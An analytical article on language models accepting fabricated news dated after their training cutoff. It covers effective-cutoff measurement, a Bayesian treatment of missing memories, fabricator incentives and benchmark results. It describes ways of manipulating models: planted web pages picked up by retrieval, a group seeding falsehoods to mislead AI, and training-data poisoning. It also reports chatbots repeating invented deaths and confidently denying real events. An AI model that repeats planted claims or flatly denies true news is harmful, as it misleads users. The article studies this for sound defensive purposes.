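# Invented recent news and language models: false claims dated after the training cutoff

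## What a knowledge cutoff is, and what invented recent news looks like

A language model learns from a large body of text that its developer stopped collecting on some date. The model contains little or no information about events after that date, and the approximate point where its information ends is called its knowledge cutoff. People keep using a model for a year or more past its cutoff, and they tell it more recent news. Much of this news is true, but some is invented, and the model has trouble telling the two apart because neither appears in its training text.

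On July 22, 2025, a post on X carried an image of a letter in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, appeared to resign. Lead Stories, in *Jerome Powell Did NOT Write a July 22 Federal Reserve Resignation Letter* (2025), judged the letter a fake, most likely made with an AI tool, and Powell was still in office the next day. Suppose that in August a user tells a model whose training data end in mid-2024, "Jerome Powell resigned as Fed chair last month." The training data identify Powell as the chair but contain no reports from July 2025. They would be the same if he had really resigned, so the lack of a report is not evidence for or against the claim. It would be strong evidence against a supposed resignation in 2022, because newspapers would have covered that widely. The model can still estimate how likely a Fed chair is to quit mid-term, but it cannot look the event up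 in what it learned.

### Why the cutoff is a blurred boundary

Developers usually publish one cutoff date per model, but the date can mean different things. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for a model that came out in September 2026, lists June 2026 as that model's "reliable knowledge cutoff", meaning the date through which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The same page gives February 2025 for an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Haiku 4.5's training text runs to July 2025. The model has therefore read something about the five months in between, but not enough to be reliable. One reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so when data collection stops, relatively little has been written about the most recent months. Similarly, in *HALLMARK* (2026), a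 benchmark for models that check whether citations are genuine, recent training data alone was not enough to make a model's judgment of recent papers reliable.

Other developers' dates are no easier to compare. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found stated cutoffs ranging from June 2024, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to June 2026. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has two cutoffs, September 2025 for pretraining (the first and largest stage, on general text) and May 2026 for the later training that shapes how the model responds. The review found no stated date for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or the Qwen models.

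Researchers have therefore tried to measure the cutoff from outside. In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date to which a model's knowledge of a given resource, such as Wikipedia, extends. For many models, this date differed drastically from the one the developer reported. They traced the mismatch to the large amount of older material in each year's web crawl and to deduplication software that misses many duplicate documents. They give the example of a person who asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice and gets the 2022 tax code.

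In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models more directly, by quizzing them on the news. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 8,400 candidate questions based on news articles from 2021 to 2025. The researchers reviewed these by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the press reported the event. A typical question was about the date of an actor's death. Models could reply that they did not know. DeepSeek-V3 also scored every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and the researchers then used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the average score dropped.

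Many models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps may correspond to separate stages of training. That may be right for some models, but in their results, models from Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot all show a drop within the same two weeks of February 2023. A shared cause in the questions or the public web data seems at least as likely as several companies having the same training schedule.

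They also compared the measured dates with what the developer declared and with what the model answered when asked for its own cutoff:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
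| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Except for GPT-4o's, the models' self-reported cutoffs are earlier than the dates their developers give, in one case by almost three years, so asking a model is a poor way to find out where its knowledge ends.

Newer models show the same blur. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts, sorted by the month in which each fact became public. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall for facts from October 2025 and reached its floor for those from June 2026, the model's official cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its floor in the same month, four months after the cutoff that OpenAI states. This month also varied by subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its floor in March 2026 on market prices, but not until August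 on economic policy and public affairs.

This affects how to date the events in a test that uses invented news. A false event set a few weeks after the official cutoff may fall in a month the model knows something about, and the model may not know about a real event from before the cutoff. It is reasonably safe to assume that the model has nothing to check a false event against only if the event is dated well past the measured drop.

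### What the model learned and what stands in front of it

A model's answers draw on its training and its context. The context is the text available to the model when it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and any documents that a search tool has fetched from the web or an archive (a step called retrieval). The context is new in each conversation, but what the model learned in training stays the same.

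A model has no internal clock, so even today's date normally has to come from its context. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines the standard template for Meta's Llama models, in which a fixed line gives December 2023 as the cutoff and the next line gives the current date. From those two lines, a model can work out that July 2025 is after its training cutoff.

Text in the context can override what a model learned in training. In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took facts that models could already answer correctly and wrote passages that contradicted them. They then measured how often each model kept its original answer, as a share of the answers that matched either the original or the planted one. With only the false passage in the context, all twelve models kept the original less than half the time. When the context also included a passage supporting the original, models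 kept it more than half the time. These models were small by the standard of late 2026, and the effect may differ in size in newer ones. Still, the result suggests that knowing a fact well gives a model limited protection against a false passage, and a model has even less protection against an invented event dated after its cutoff.

### The fabricated update

A fabricated update is an invented claim that something the model learned in training has changed since its cutoff. It can be easier for the model to accept than an ordinary lie because it doesn't contradict the training data. For example, "Powell resigned in July" is consistent with everything the model learned about Powell's time as Fed chair, while "Powell was never chair of the Fed" is not.

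Most examples are invented appointments (including departures from office), deaths, retractions or policy reversals. People fall for invented departures too, as the fake Powell resignation letter shows. Senator Mike Lee shared it with the words "Powell's out!" and soon deleted the post. The Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee deletes post celebrating fake Powell resignation letter* reported that he was still not entirely sure the letter was fake. According to Banking Dive, he said he deleted the post because he had not seen the news anywhere else. A model without a search tool cannot check whether other outlets are reporting a story.

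In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes a short answer above the search results, told users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article on a site named WKNA49 alongside an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the story to a Reddit group with 45,000 subscribers who post absurd falsehoods to mislead AI systems.

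Invented retractions are less sensational and probably harder to catch. Journals do withdraw well-known papers. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* covers one from May 2025 that had collected hundreds of citations before its retraction. A model with a cutoff before the retraction would have information only about the paper. Models' memory is unreliable even for older retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models about 161 high-profile retracted articles, and in over 80 percent of cases each model answered that the article had not been retracted. A model is therefore unlikely to recognize that a user has invented a retraction, and it has good reason to distrust its own memory of retractions.

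On the morning of April 7, 2025, posts on X falsely claimed that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. The S&P 500 rose by more than 7 percent, then lost nearly all of that gain when the White House called the story fake (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*). The posts had exaggerated a noncommittal answer Hassett gave in an interview, and CNBC's anchors then repeated the claim (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*). Two days after the false report, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, but not China. A model with a March 2025 cutoff would have had no basis in its training data for rejecting the first report and accepting the second.

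Three other problems look similar and need separate treatment. One is outdated information, which used to be true. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B about lead levels in factory workers' blood, it answered from older American standards with no sign of uncertainty about whether they were current, although the European Union had set a stricter limit in February 2024. Nobody had deceived the model, and the remedy was for it to accept an update, which is also what a fabricator wants it to do.

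A model can also make up news itself. On questions about events after its measured cutoff, GPT-OSS-120B declined to answer only 32 percent of the time, and its average score was 0.19 out of 2, so most of its attempts were wrong. These errors did not come from an outside source.

The last case is old falsehoods that carry no date. Test claims built by Su and colleagues show how these differ from claims about later events. For plain misinformation, they swapped one name in a true statement for another. For a change over time, they made the same kind of swap and added a future period, so that Elon Musk became the chief executive of Google in 2035. The undated claim contradicts what the model learned, whereas the dated claim and what the model learned could both be true.

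### How an invention reaches the model

The simplest way for invented news to reach a model is for the user to state it, as in the Powell message. The model then has only the user's word and its own estimate of how plausible the claim is.

The second route is a retrieved page, which takes little effort to create. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes making a personal web page about a hot-dog-eating championship, supposedly held in South Dakota in 2026, that never existed. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite Schneier's title, that speed suggests the chatbots found the page through web search, since training takes far longer. Retrieval can supply genuine news from after a model's cutoff, but it can also supply invented news. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which reports an experiment on systems that forecast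 events from news articles, points out that the two look alike to a model that cannot check events after its cutoff.

Finally, a false report can enter the training data of a later model. Lawfare describes the Pravda network, about 150 Moscow-based sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, partly to infect AI models. Experiments confirm that this method can work. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents, and at a dose of 1,000 the models gave the planted answer to a direct question 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. Su and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a mixture in which a third of the data was false, and its rate of correct answers fell by 37.6 percent. Correct evidence in the context restored the right answers. Unlike in the other two routes, the cutoff has moved past the false report by the time it is in the training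 data, which may also include what everyone else wrote about the same weeks. If the report invented an official's resignation, for example, a year of articles in which the official is still at work may counter it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A deference rule is any instruction or trained habit that makes a model accept claims from its user or its sources about events after its cutoff. Developers have reason to want one, because a model that always put its training data ahead of newer information would be useless for current affairs. The rule may be a sentence in the developer's instructions or an unwritten tendency that training happened to reward.

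Such a rule is meant to keep a model from rejecting real news, which is a common enough error. In January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and a version with a cutoff of September 2024 answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, went further and suggested that the user had come across misinformation. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) attributes the error to the software that decides when to search, since ChatGPT answered correctly two days later after searching the web. The missing search explains why the model lacked the news, but not why it denied the event instead of saying it did not know. Grok, the chatbot on X, similarly wrote that Mark Carney "has never been Prime Minister" of Canada, according to rdnewsnow, and stood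 by the answer when users objected. Carney took office in March 2025, and the stated cutoff for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 is November 2024, so outdated training data is the likely cause.

The opposite error is accepting a fabricated update, as when Search Assist reported two deaths from rabies. A rule that only makes a model more likely to accept updates will lead it to reject fewer genuine ones but accept more invented ones. To reduce both errors, the rule would have to use a feature that distinguishes genuine updates from invented ones.

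Two questions remain. The first is whether adding a date after the cutoff to a false claim makes a model more likely to accept it, and how much of any difference comes from the date itself and how much from the model's ignorance of the subject. The second is whether, given the answer, a deference rule can still work when a true report that Maduro is in American custody sounds no more probable than a false one that Powell has resigned.

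## Why a date after the cutoff removes evidence against a claim

Suppose a user tells a model that a company has a new chief executive. Whether the model should accept this depends on how often companies replace their chief executives, how reliable such reports are, and whether the model learned of the change in training. The last factor provides no evidence either way if the claimed change came after the cutoff, as with Powell's supposed resignation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference this makes.

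### The calculation

The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2, for example, is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For a reported change,

O₁ = O₀ × L × M

- O₀ is the prior odds, before anyone reports the change.
- L is the likelihood ratio of the report: how probable the report is if the change happened, divided by how probable it is if the change did not happen.
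- M is the same ratio for the model's failure to remember the change.
- O₁ is the resulting odds. The corresponding probability is O₁/(1 + O₁).

Multiplying L by M assumes that, once we fix whether the change happened, the report and the model's memory are independent.

Suppose companies change chief executives at a rate of r = 0.10 a year, and t = 1.5 years have passed since the cutoff. The probability of at least one change at a given company is 1 − e^(−rt), or about 0.14, which gives prior odds of 0.16. Suppose also that the report is nine times as probable if there was a change as if there was none, so L = 9. The model would have no memory of a change whether or not one happened, so M = 1. The posterior odds are about 1.46, and the probability that the report is true is about 0.59.

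Suppose the same claim is about an 18-month period well before the cutoff, and the model has a 95 percent chance of recalling a real change. The chance that it recalls no change is then 0.05 if there was one and 1 if there wasn't (ignoring false memories). M is therefore 0.05, and the odds and the probability both fall to about 0.07.

The report and the prior are the same in both cases. The later date removes a reason to doubt the claim but adds no support for it. A model that accepted the later claim more readily would therefore be reasoning correctly, up to a point.

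Real reports usually name the new chief executive. Any particular name is much less likely than a change of some kind, but a fabricator also has to pick one name out of many. If the fabricator's choice is as plausible as the company's would have been, the two effects cancel. An implausible name makes the report less likely to be true.

### When a failure to remember counts as evidence

Philosophers have studied the same inference in people. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, uses Sanford Goldberg's idea of "coverage", the assurance that "if p were true, I would have heard about it by now". A person has coverage when their community includes informants who quickly discover and report facts of that kind, and those reports reach that person. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list Goldberg's conditions, one of which is that enough time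 has passed for the news to arrive. No news reaches a model after its cutoff, however much time passes, so a post-cutoff claim always fails this condition.

People seem to weigh their own ignorance in roughly this way. *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981) describes an experiment in which people rated a statement as less likely to be true when someone did not know of it. The effect was stronger for important statements and for experts. Both correspond to a smaller M in the formula, since an expert would probably have heard of an important event.

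Coverage is poor for minor facts. Levy's example is a video arguing that the Santorini volcano erupted around 2500 BCE, about 900 years earlier than the accepted date. The news might well have ignored such a revision, so a layperson cannot dismiss the video just because they never heard of one. Models have a similar weakness. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), leading models store rare facts at nearly the same rate as popular ones but recall them less easily. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked models 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which several accounts exist. The strongest models almost always recalled at least one verified answer but often missed others. A model that remembers who once ran a small firm may therefore fail to recall the successor, even one who took over years before the cutoff.

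Retractions are an extreme case because the models in Thelwall's test missed over 80 percent of them. M for a retraction before the cutoff is therefore above 0.8, and moving the claim past the cutoff raises the odds by less than a quarter. A fabricator gains far more from a late date when inventing the departure of a famous official.

Under this formula, a careful reasoner would use the date only to judge whether it would have known of the event. If two claims had equal priors and equally good reports, it would accept one about an obscure event before the cutoff as readily as one about an event after it. If models still accept the claim about the later event more readily, they are responding to the date itself.

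M changes gradually around the cutoff because the cutoff is blurred. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a search for 416 Federal Reserve documents that found 68 percent of those released up to 2021 and none released from 2023 on. The latest one it found was from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. A model might have an even chance of knowing about a real change in a period it knows only in part. M is then 0.5, and the chief executive example gives 0.42.

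Models do not reliably make this distinction. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small models a question and a source that did not contain the item asked about. They varied only whether the source covered everything the question asked about, including the right period. If it did, the right answer was "no"; otherwise it was "unknown". Without special instructions, the models answered "no" in 37 to 76 percent of the cases where they should have answered "unknown". Explaining the rule reduced this error in all three, but two then answered "unknown" more often when "no" was justified. The tests used documents in the context, so they do not directly measure how models treat gaps in their training data. But the same mistake about training data would explain why ChatGPT told Wired that Maduro's capture "didn't happen".

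The prior can also be wrong, because it depends on how much time the model assumes has passed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examined 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. On average, the models wrote as if the current year were within about ten months of their training cutoff. A model with no date in its context may therefore assume that hardly any time has passed. If it assumes three months instead of 18, the prior for a new chief executive drops from 0.14 to about 0.02, and the same report raises the probability only to 0.19.

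### How often things change

Any claim dated after the cutoff could describe a real change, but the prior probability of that change varies greatly from claim to claim. The table assumes an 18-month gap for the first four rows and gives the probability that a report is true if L is 9 or 3. The last column gives the value of L at which the claim is as likely to be true as false.

| Reported change | Prior | Probability if L = 9 | Probability if L = 3 | L needed for 0.5 |
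|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's chief executive has changed | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 6 |
| A man aged 80 at the cutoff has died | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 11 |
| A man aged 50 at the cutoff has died | 0.008 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 130 |
| The US has repealed a constitutional amendment | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 160 |
| A journal has retracted a given paper | 0.0012 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 830 |
| The Fed's latest rate change reversed direction | about 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1 |

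The 10 percent rate for chief executives is slightly below the real one. *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, counted 168 new chief executives in 2025 among 1,500 large and smaller US companies, or about 11 percent. Rates ranged from 8 percent in financial services to 14 percent in healthcare and in technology, media and telecommunications. Over 18 months, these rates give priors from 0.11 to 0.19 and, with L = 9, final probabilities from 0.53 to 0.68. The rate has not changed much since. Russell Reynolds' *Global CEO Turnover Index* counted 30 transitions at S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026, down from 36 a year earlier.

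The chance that an officeholder has left by a given date has to be estimated separately for each public office. Powell's term as Fed chair was due to end in May 2026, so a claim in August 2025 that he had left implied an unusual early departure. By the summer of 2026, a claim that the Fed had a new chair would have been consistent with the scheduled end of his term.

The priors for deaths come from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which puts a man's chance of dying within a year at 0.5 percent at age 50, 5.6 percent at 80 and 16 percent at 90. These are population averages, and prominent people probably live somewhat longer. For a man of 90, the 18-month prior is 0.24, and a report with L = 9 raises it to 0.74.

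The same table would have cast doubt on the story that Trump and Vance had both died. If the deaths are independent, the chance that two men aged about 80 and 41 both die within a year is about 1 in 5,500, and it is lower still if both must die of rabies, the supposed cause. But even a respectable source can be wrong about a death. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that Der Spiegel published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, almost six years before he died.

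*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 107 million works published from 1992 to 2021, of which journals had retracted about 31,000. The retraction rate was 0.12 percent for papers published in 2021 and had been doubling every five to six years. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) gives earlier estimates, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 percent.

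The table's prior is on the high side, since 0.12 percent covers every retraction so far and the median delay before retraction is about two years. Retraction rates also vary widely by field and country. Computer science had about 4.5 times the overall rate, though patchy records of conference papers may inflate that figure. The rate for papers from the United States was about a fifth of the average. At 4.5 times the overall rate, the probability is still only about 0.05 for a report with L = 9.

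A model can still have good reason to believe a report of a retraction. The table holds L constant to show the effect of the prior, but false reports about any one paper are rare too. Hardly anyone has a reason to invent a retraction for a randomly chosen article, so an ordinary user's report could easily have an L above 830. L is lower when someone is trying to discredit a particular paper, because false reports about that paper are then much more common.

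Policy reversals have no single base rate, because some policies are much easier for a government to undo than others. *Reading or Remembering?* tested the simple rule that the Federal Reserve's next rate change would go in the same direction as its last one before the year in question. The rule scored 0.54, little better than a coin toss. This suggests a prior of roughly one half that a given change went the other way, but only if we already know that the Fed changed rates. The United States has repealed only one constitutional amendment, Prohibition, in the 235 years since it adopted the Bill of Rights. The tariff pause of April 2025 was somewhere in between, and a model would have had to estimate the prior for it from the politics of that month.

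### The fabricator chooses the date

Someone who invents an event can choose its date, unlike someone honestly reporting a real one. Because developers publish training cutoffs, a fabricator can easily pick a date that the model has no information about. Writing "last month" instead of "in 2022" takes no extra effort. If a model is lenient toward claims with recent dates, fabricators have a reason to use those dates.

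Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that people can send without effort or penalty and that the receiver cannot check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such messages are informative. In its example, a company must give a worker either a demanding job or an easy one, and only the worker knows her ability. If she would dislike a job that does not suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from her word. When her incentive to lie is limited, the company can still learn something from what she says. A fabricator is like the worker who always wants the demanding job, because the fabricator wants the model to accept the claim whether or not it is true.

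Suppose that L is 9, and that fabricators notice that a model treats recent news as true and triple the number of false reports about new chief executives. A false report is now three times as probable, so L falls to 3 and the probability drops from 0.59 to 0.33.

Suppose a model accepts any claim that is more likely true than false. Each falsehood it accepts benefits a fabricator, so false reports keep increasing until L reaches about 6, where the probability that a report is true is one half. At that point the model has no more reason to accept a report than to reject it. Real fabricators are less organized than this, and most know little about how a given model behaves, but accepting false reports still encourages more of them.

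The date could become mild evidence against a claim. If 60 percent of true reports concern events after the cutoff and fabricators date all of their events after it, a post-cutoff date multiplies L by 0.6. In the original example, this lowers the probability from 0.59 to 0.47. The factor may be closer to 1 in practice, because people have good reason to tell a model about events it does not know. I expect the growing number of false reports to matter more than this factor.

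*Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?* (2019) studied eBay sellers in 2005 and 2006 who promised to give money to charity in a way that buyers could not verify. The promise cost nothing to make. These sellers had lower quality ratings than those whose donations buyers could verify. Their listings were also less likely to sell, mainly in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when charity listings of both kinds rose sharply. Yet the items that did sell fetched higher prices, so the promise still had some value to sellers. Buyers could choose verifiable listings instead. A model without a search tool has no such alternative, so it should be more vulnerable than those buyers were to claims that take no effort to make.

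### If most people are honest

One objection is that this treats users as liars, when most people who mention the news to a model are telling the truth as they know it. Farrell and Rabin themselves note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. The objection is largely right about ordinary conversations, and the formula can account for it.

Let s be the share of possible reporters who are honest. Assume that honest people report a change only if it happened, and that dishonest people report it either way. Then L = 1/(1 − s). L is 9 if 89 percent of them are honest, and 3 if 67 percent are. If 99 percent are honest, L is 100 and the probability in the chief executive example rises to 0.94, so a model that doubted such a user would usually be wrong.

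But honest people make mistakes, and they pass on other people's inventions. Senator Lee may not have been lying when he shared the fake Powell letter. If honest people report a change 2 percent of the time when there was none, L falls from 100 to about 34, and the probability falls to 0.84. At that error rate, L could not exceed 50 even if everyone were honest.

The share of honest reporters also differs between settings. Someone who asks an assistant to draft a letter to a company's chief executive gains nothing by giving the wrong name, since the letter would go to the wrong person. The author of a web page about a disputed election or a thinly traded stock may gain a lot from a false report. The same sentence, with the same date, could have a 0.94 probability of being true in the private conversation and a 0.33 probability on the web page. A model that learned to accept recent news from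 cooperative users would therefore accept too many false claims if it treated retrieved pages the same way.

Counting people can also be misleading, because a fabricator can publish far more than an honest person does. Suppose again that 99 percent of people are honest and make no mistakes, but each dishonest person publishes 50 false pages for every report an honest person would make. For every 100 people, there will be 99 honest reports and 50 false ones if the change is real, and the same 50 false ones if it never happened. A model that sees a random one of these reports should give it an L of about 3, the same as if a third of the people were dishonest and everyone reported once.

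## Do models accept false claims more readily when the event is recent?

A model that followed the formula above would accept more false claims about events after its cutoff, because it has no memory to weigh against them. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested whether real models behave this way, using 3,629 English questions about news events from TiEBe, an existing collection that dates each event. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, and 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026. The six models' stated cutoffs fall between those two periods, from June to October 2024. The models are OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was unavailable when the researchers ran the earlier questions, so it has results only for the later ones.

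For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length in the style of a news report. One supports the correct answer, one supports a false answer, and one leaves the question open. For example, one question is about whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The true passage names Xavier Becerra and the false one names Julian Castro. Each model also answered every question without a passage, which showed what it could answer from training alone.

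The main measure is false-answer adoption, the share of cases in which a model gives the planted false answer after reading the false passage. Declining to answer or giving a different wrong answer does not count as adoption. In the standard prompt, called Baseline, the researchers told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, warned that the passage might be incorrect, and asked for the answer the model believed if the two disagreed.

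### Before and after the cutoff

All five models with results for both periods adopted more false answers after the cutoff. The table gives percentages under the Baseline prompt.

| Model | False answers adopted, before cutoff | False answers adopted, after cutoff | Correct answers from true passages, before | Correct answers from true passages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 86.9 |
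| o4-mini | 33.9 | 80.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1 | 94.1 | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 71.6 | – | 71.6 |

The increase was 47 to 49 points for o4-mini and GPT-5.1, and 8 to 14 points for the other three models, which already adopted about four in five false answers about older events.

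The results for true passages matter just as much, because a model should accept genuine updates and reject false ones. Before the cutoff, GPT-5.1 mostly did this, taking the answer from 92 percent of true passages and 43 percent of false ones. After the cutoff, it took the answer from 87 percent of true passages and 92 percent of false ones, so its acceptance of a report was almost no evidence that the report was true. Claude 3.7 adopted the fewest false answers after the cutoff, but it was just as unlikely to use true passages.

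When the passage left the question open, the models often declined to answer questions about later events. GPT-5.1 declined 5 percent of the earlier questions and 60 percent of the later ones, and Llama 4 declined 15 and 64 percent. But when a passage offered an answer, the models usually adopted it. Lai and Huang also tested a prompt that instructed models to ignore their own knowledge and use only the passage. Under that prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted 92.8 percent of false answers about later events, only slightly more than under Baseline. Only o4-mini and Claude 3.7 adopted noticeably fewer under Baseline, by 14 and 17 points.

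The wording of the Baseline prompt probably raised these rates. It allowed a model to decline if it did not know the answer, but it also told the model to use the passage, so a model with no knowledge of an event could reasonably repeat the passage. The prompt also required a bare answer, so a model could not write "according to the passage". Adoption therefore measures repetition rather than belief, and the two may differ more for recent events. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained small models to treat facts in the prompt as their own knowledge. The training worked less well for facts dated after the cutoff, which the models kept attributing to the prompt.

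### The date or plain ignorance?

The models could not answer many of the earlier questions either. If ignorance alone explains the increase, they should adopt false answers to those questions about as often as false answers about later events. Lai and Huang give the rates in an appendix. The last column below is each model's rate for all later questions minus its rate for the earlier questions it could not answer.

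| Model | Earlier questions it could answer | Earlier questions it could not answer | Later questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 91.6 | 93.4 | +1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 92.8 | 88.8 | −4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74.1 | 94.0 | 94.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 76.4 | 92.0 | +15.6 |
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 53.8 | 80.5 | +26.7 |

For DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, lack of knowledge is enough to explain the whole increase. They adopted more than 91 percent of false answers about older events that they could not recall, and a later date barely changed that rate. Llama 4 was slightly less likely to adopt a false answer about a later event.

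GPT-5.1 and o4-mini are different because ignorance accounts for only about two thirds of GPT-5.1's 49-point increase and less than half of o4-mini's. The remaining differences are far too large to be sampling error, which is about two points for each model. They are probably slightly understated, because the models could answer some of the later questions without a passage (5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 10 percent for o4-mini). If the models resisted false answers to those questions as well as they did on earlier ones, the differences grow to about 18 points for GPT-5.1 and 33 for o4-mini.

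One explanation is that these two models detect that a date falls after their cutoff and rely more on the passage. The comparison does not establish this, because the researchers asked each question only once without a passage, and a model that failed to answer might still have learned something about the event. It might recall the right name when the passage raised the subject, or have learned enough to recognize that the planted name was wrong. It might also keep its own wrong answer. Any of these would lower adoption for older events, and none is likely for an event that was not in the model's training data. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini were also much better than the other three at rejecting false passages when they knew the answer, so they may make better use of partial knowledge.

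Lai and Huang recorded whether a model gave a wrong answer or declined when it had no passage, but the appendix combines the two. Separating them would help test whether partial knowledge explains the difference. If it does, then for earlier events, models should adopt the false claim more often on questions they declined than on those they answered wrongly, at a rate closer to the one for later events.

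The questions may also differ. GPT-5.1 could answer 78 percent of the earlier questions, so the rest are those it found hardest, perhaps because they ask about obscure details or have debatable answers. The later questions cover major events as well as obscure ones. Lai and Huang acknowledge that the two periods differ in topic and difficulty.

The published figures allow a rough comparison between the two batches of later questions. Adoption rose by 2 to 4 percentage points in all six models from the first batch (November 2024 to November 2025) to the second (December 2025 to April 2026). For GPT-5.1, it went from about 90 to 94 percent. A preference for recent dates could explain the rise, but so could the blurred cutoff, since models may know a little about late 2024 and nothing about 2026.

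FutureBench has other limits. Its passages give no source, so a model could not tell a national newspaper from an anonymous post. Gemini wrote the passages and judged the answers, and no human checked its judgments. GPT-5.1, as a second judge, agreed with Gemini on 92 percent of a sample of 200 answers and on 99 percent of a larger set. Judging errors of a few percentage points would not remove the differences for GPT-5.1 and o4-mini. The models tested are also fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

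### Checking and warnings

Lai and Huang tried an obvious remedy, asking the model to check the passage. In their Verify prompt, they ask the model to first judge whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and to decline to answer if it is not. They also ask it to base its answer primarily on the passage.

For events before the cutoff, every model adopted the false answer more often under Verify than under Baseline. The rate rose from 43 to 75 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 34 to 87 percent for o4-mini. Under Verify, o4-mini changed to the false answer on 976 questions and away from it on only six. In the question about Biden's nominee, it answered Becerra under Baseline despite the false passage, but changed to Castro under Verify.

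The results after the cutoff were mixed:

| Model | False answers adopted, Baseline | False answers adopted, Verify | Correct answers from true passages, Baseline | Correct answers from true passages, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6 | 60.9 | 71.6 | 56.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
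| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.1 | 94.0 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 94.2 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

Three models adopted fewer false answers, but they did so by answering less often. Claude 3.7 stopped giving the planted answer to 247 questions, declining to answer 243 of them and answering four correctly. It also declined to answer 290 questions that it had previously answered correctly from a true passage.

In every model, the rate of correct answers fell by more than the rate of false ones. Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common false passages are and how much harm they do. For Claude 3.7, correct answers on true passages fell by 15.6 points and false answers fell by 10.7 points. If nine passages in ten are true, the prompt is worth using only if a false answer does at least 13 times as much harm as a missing correct one.

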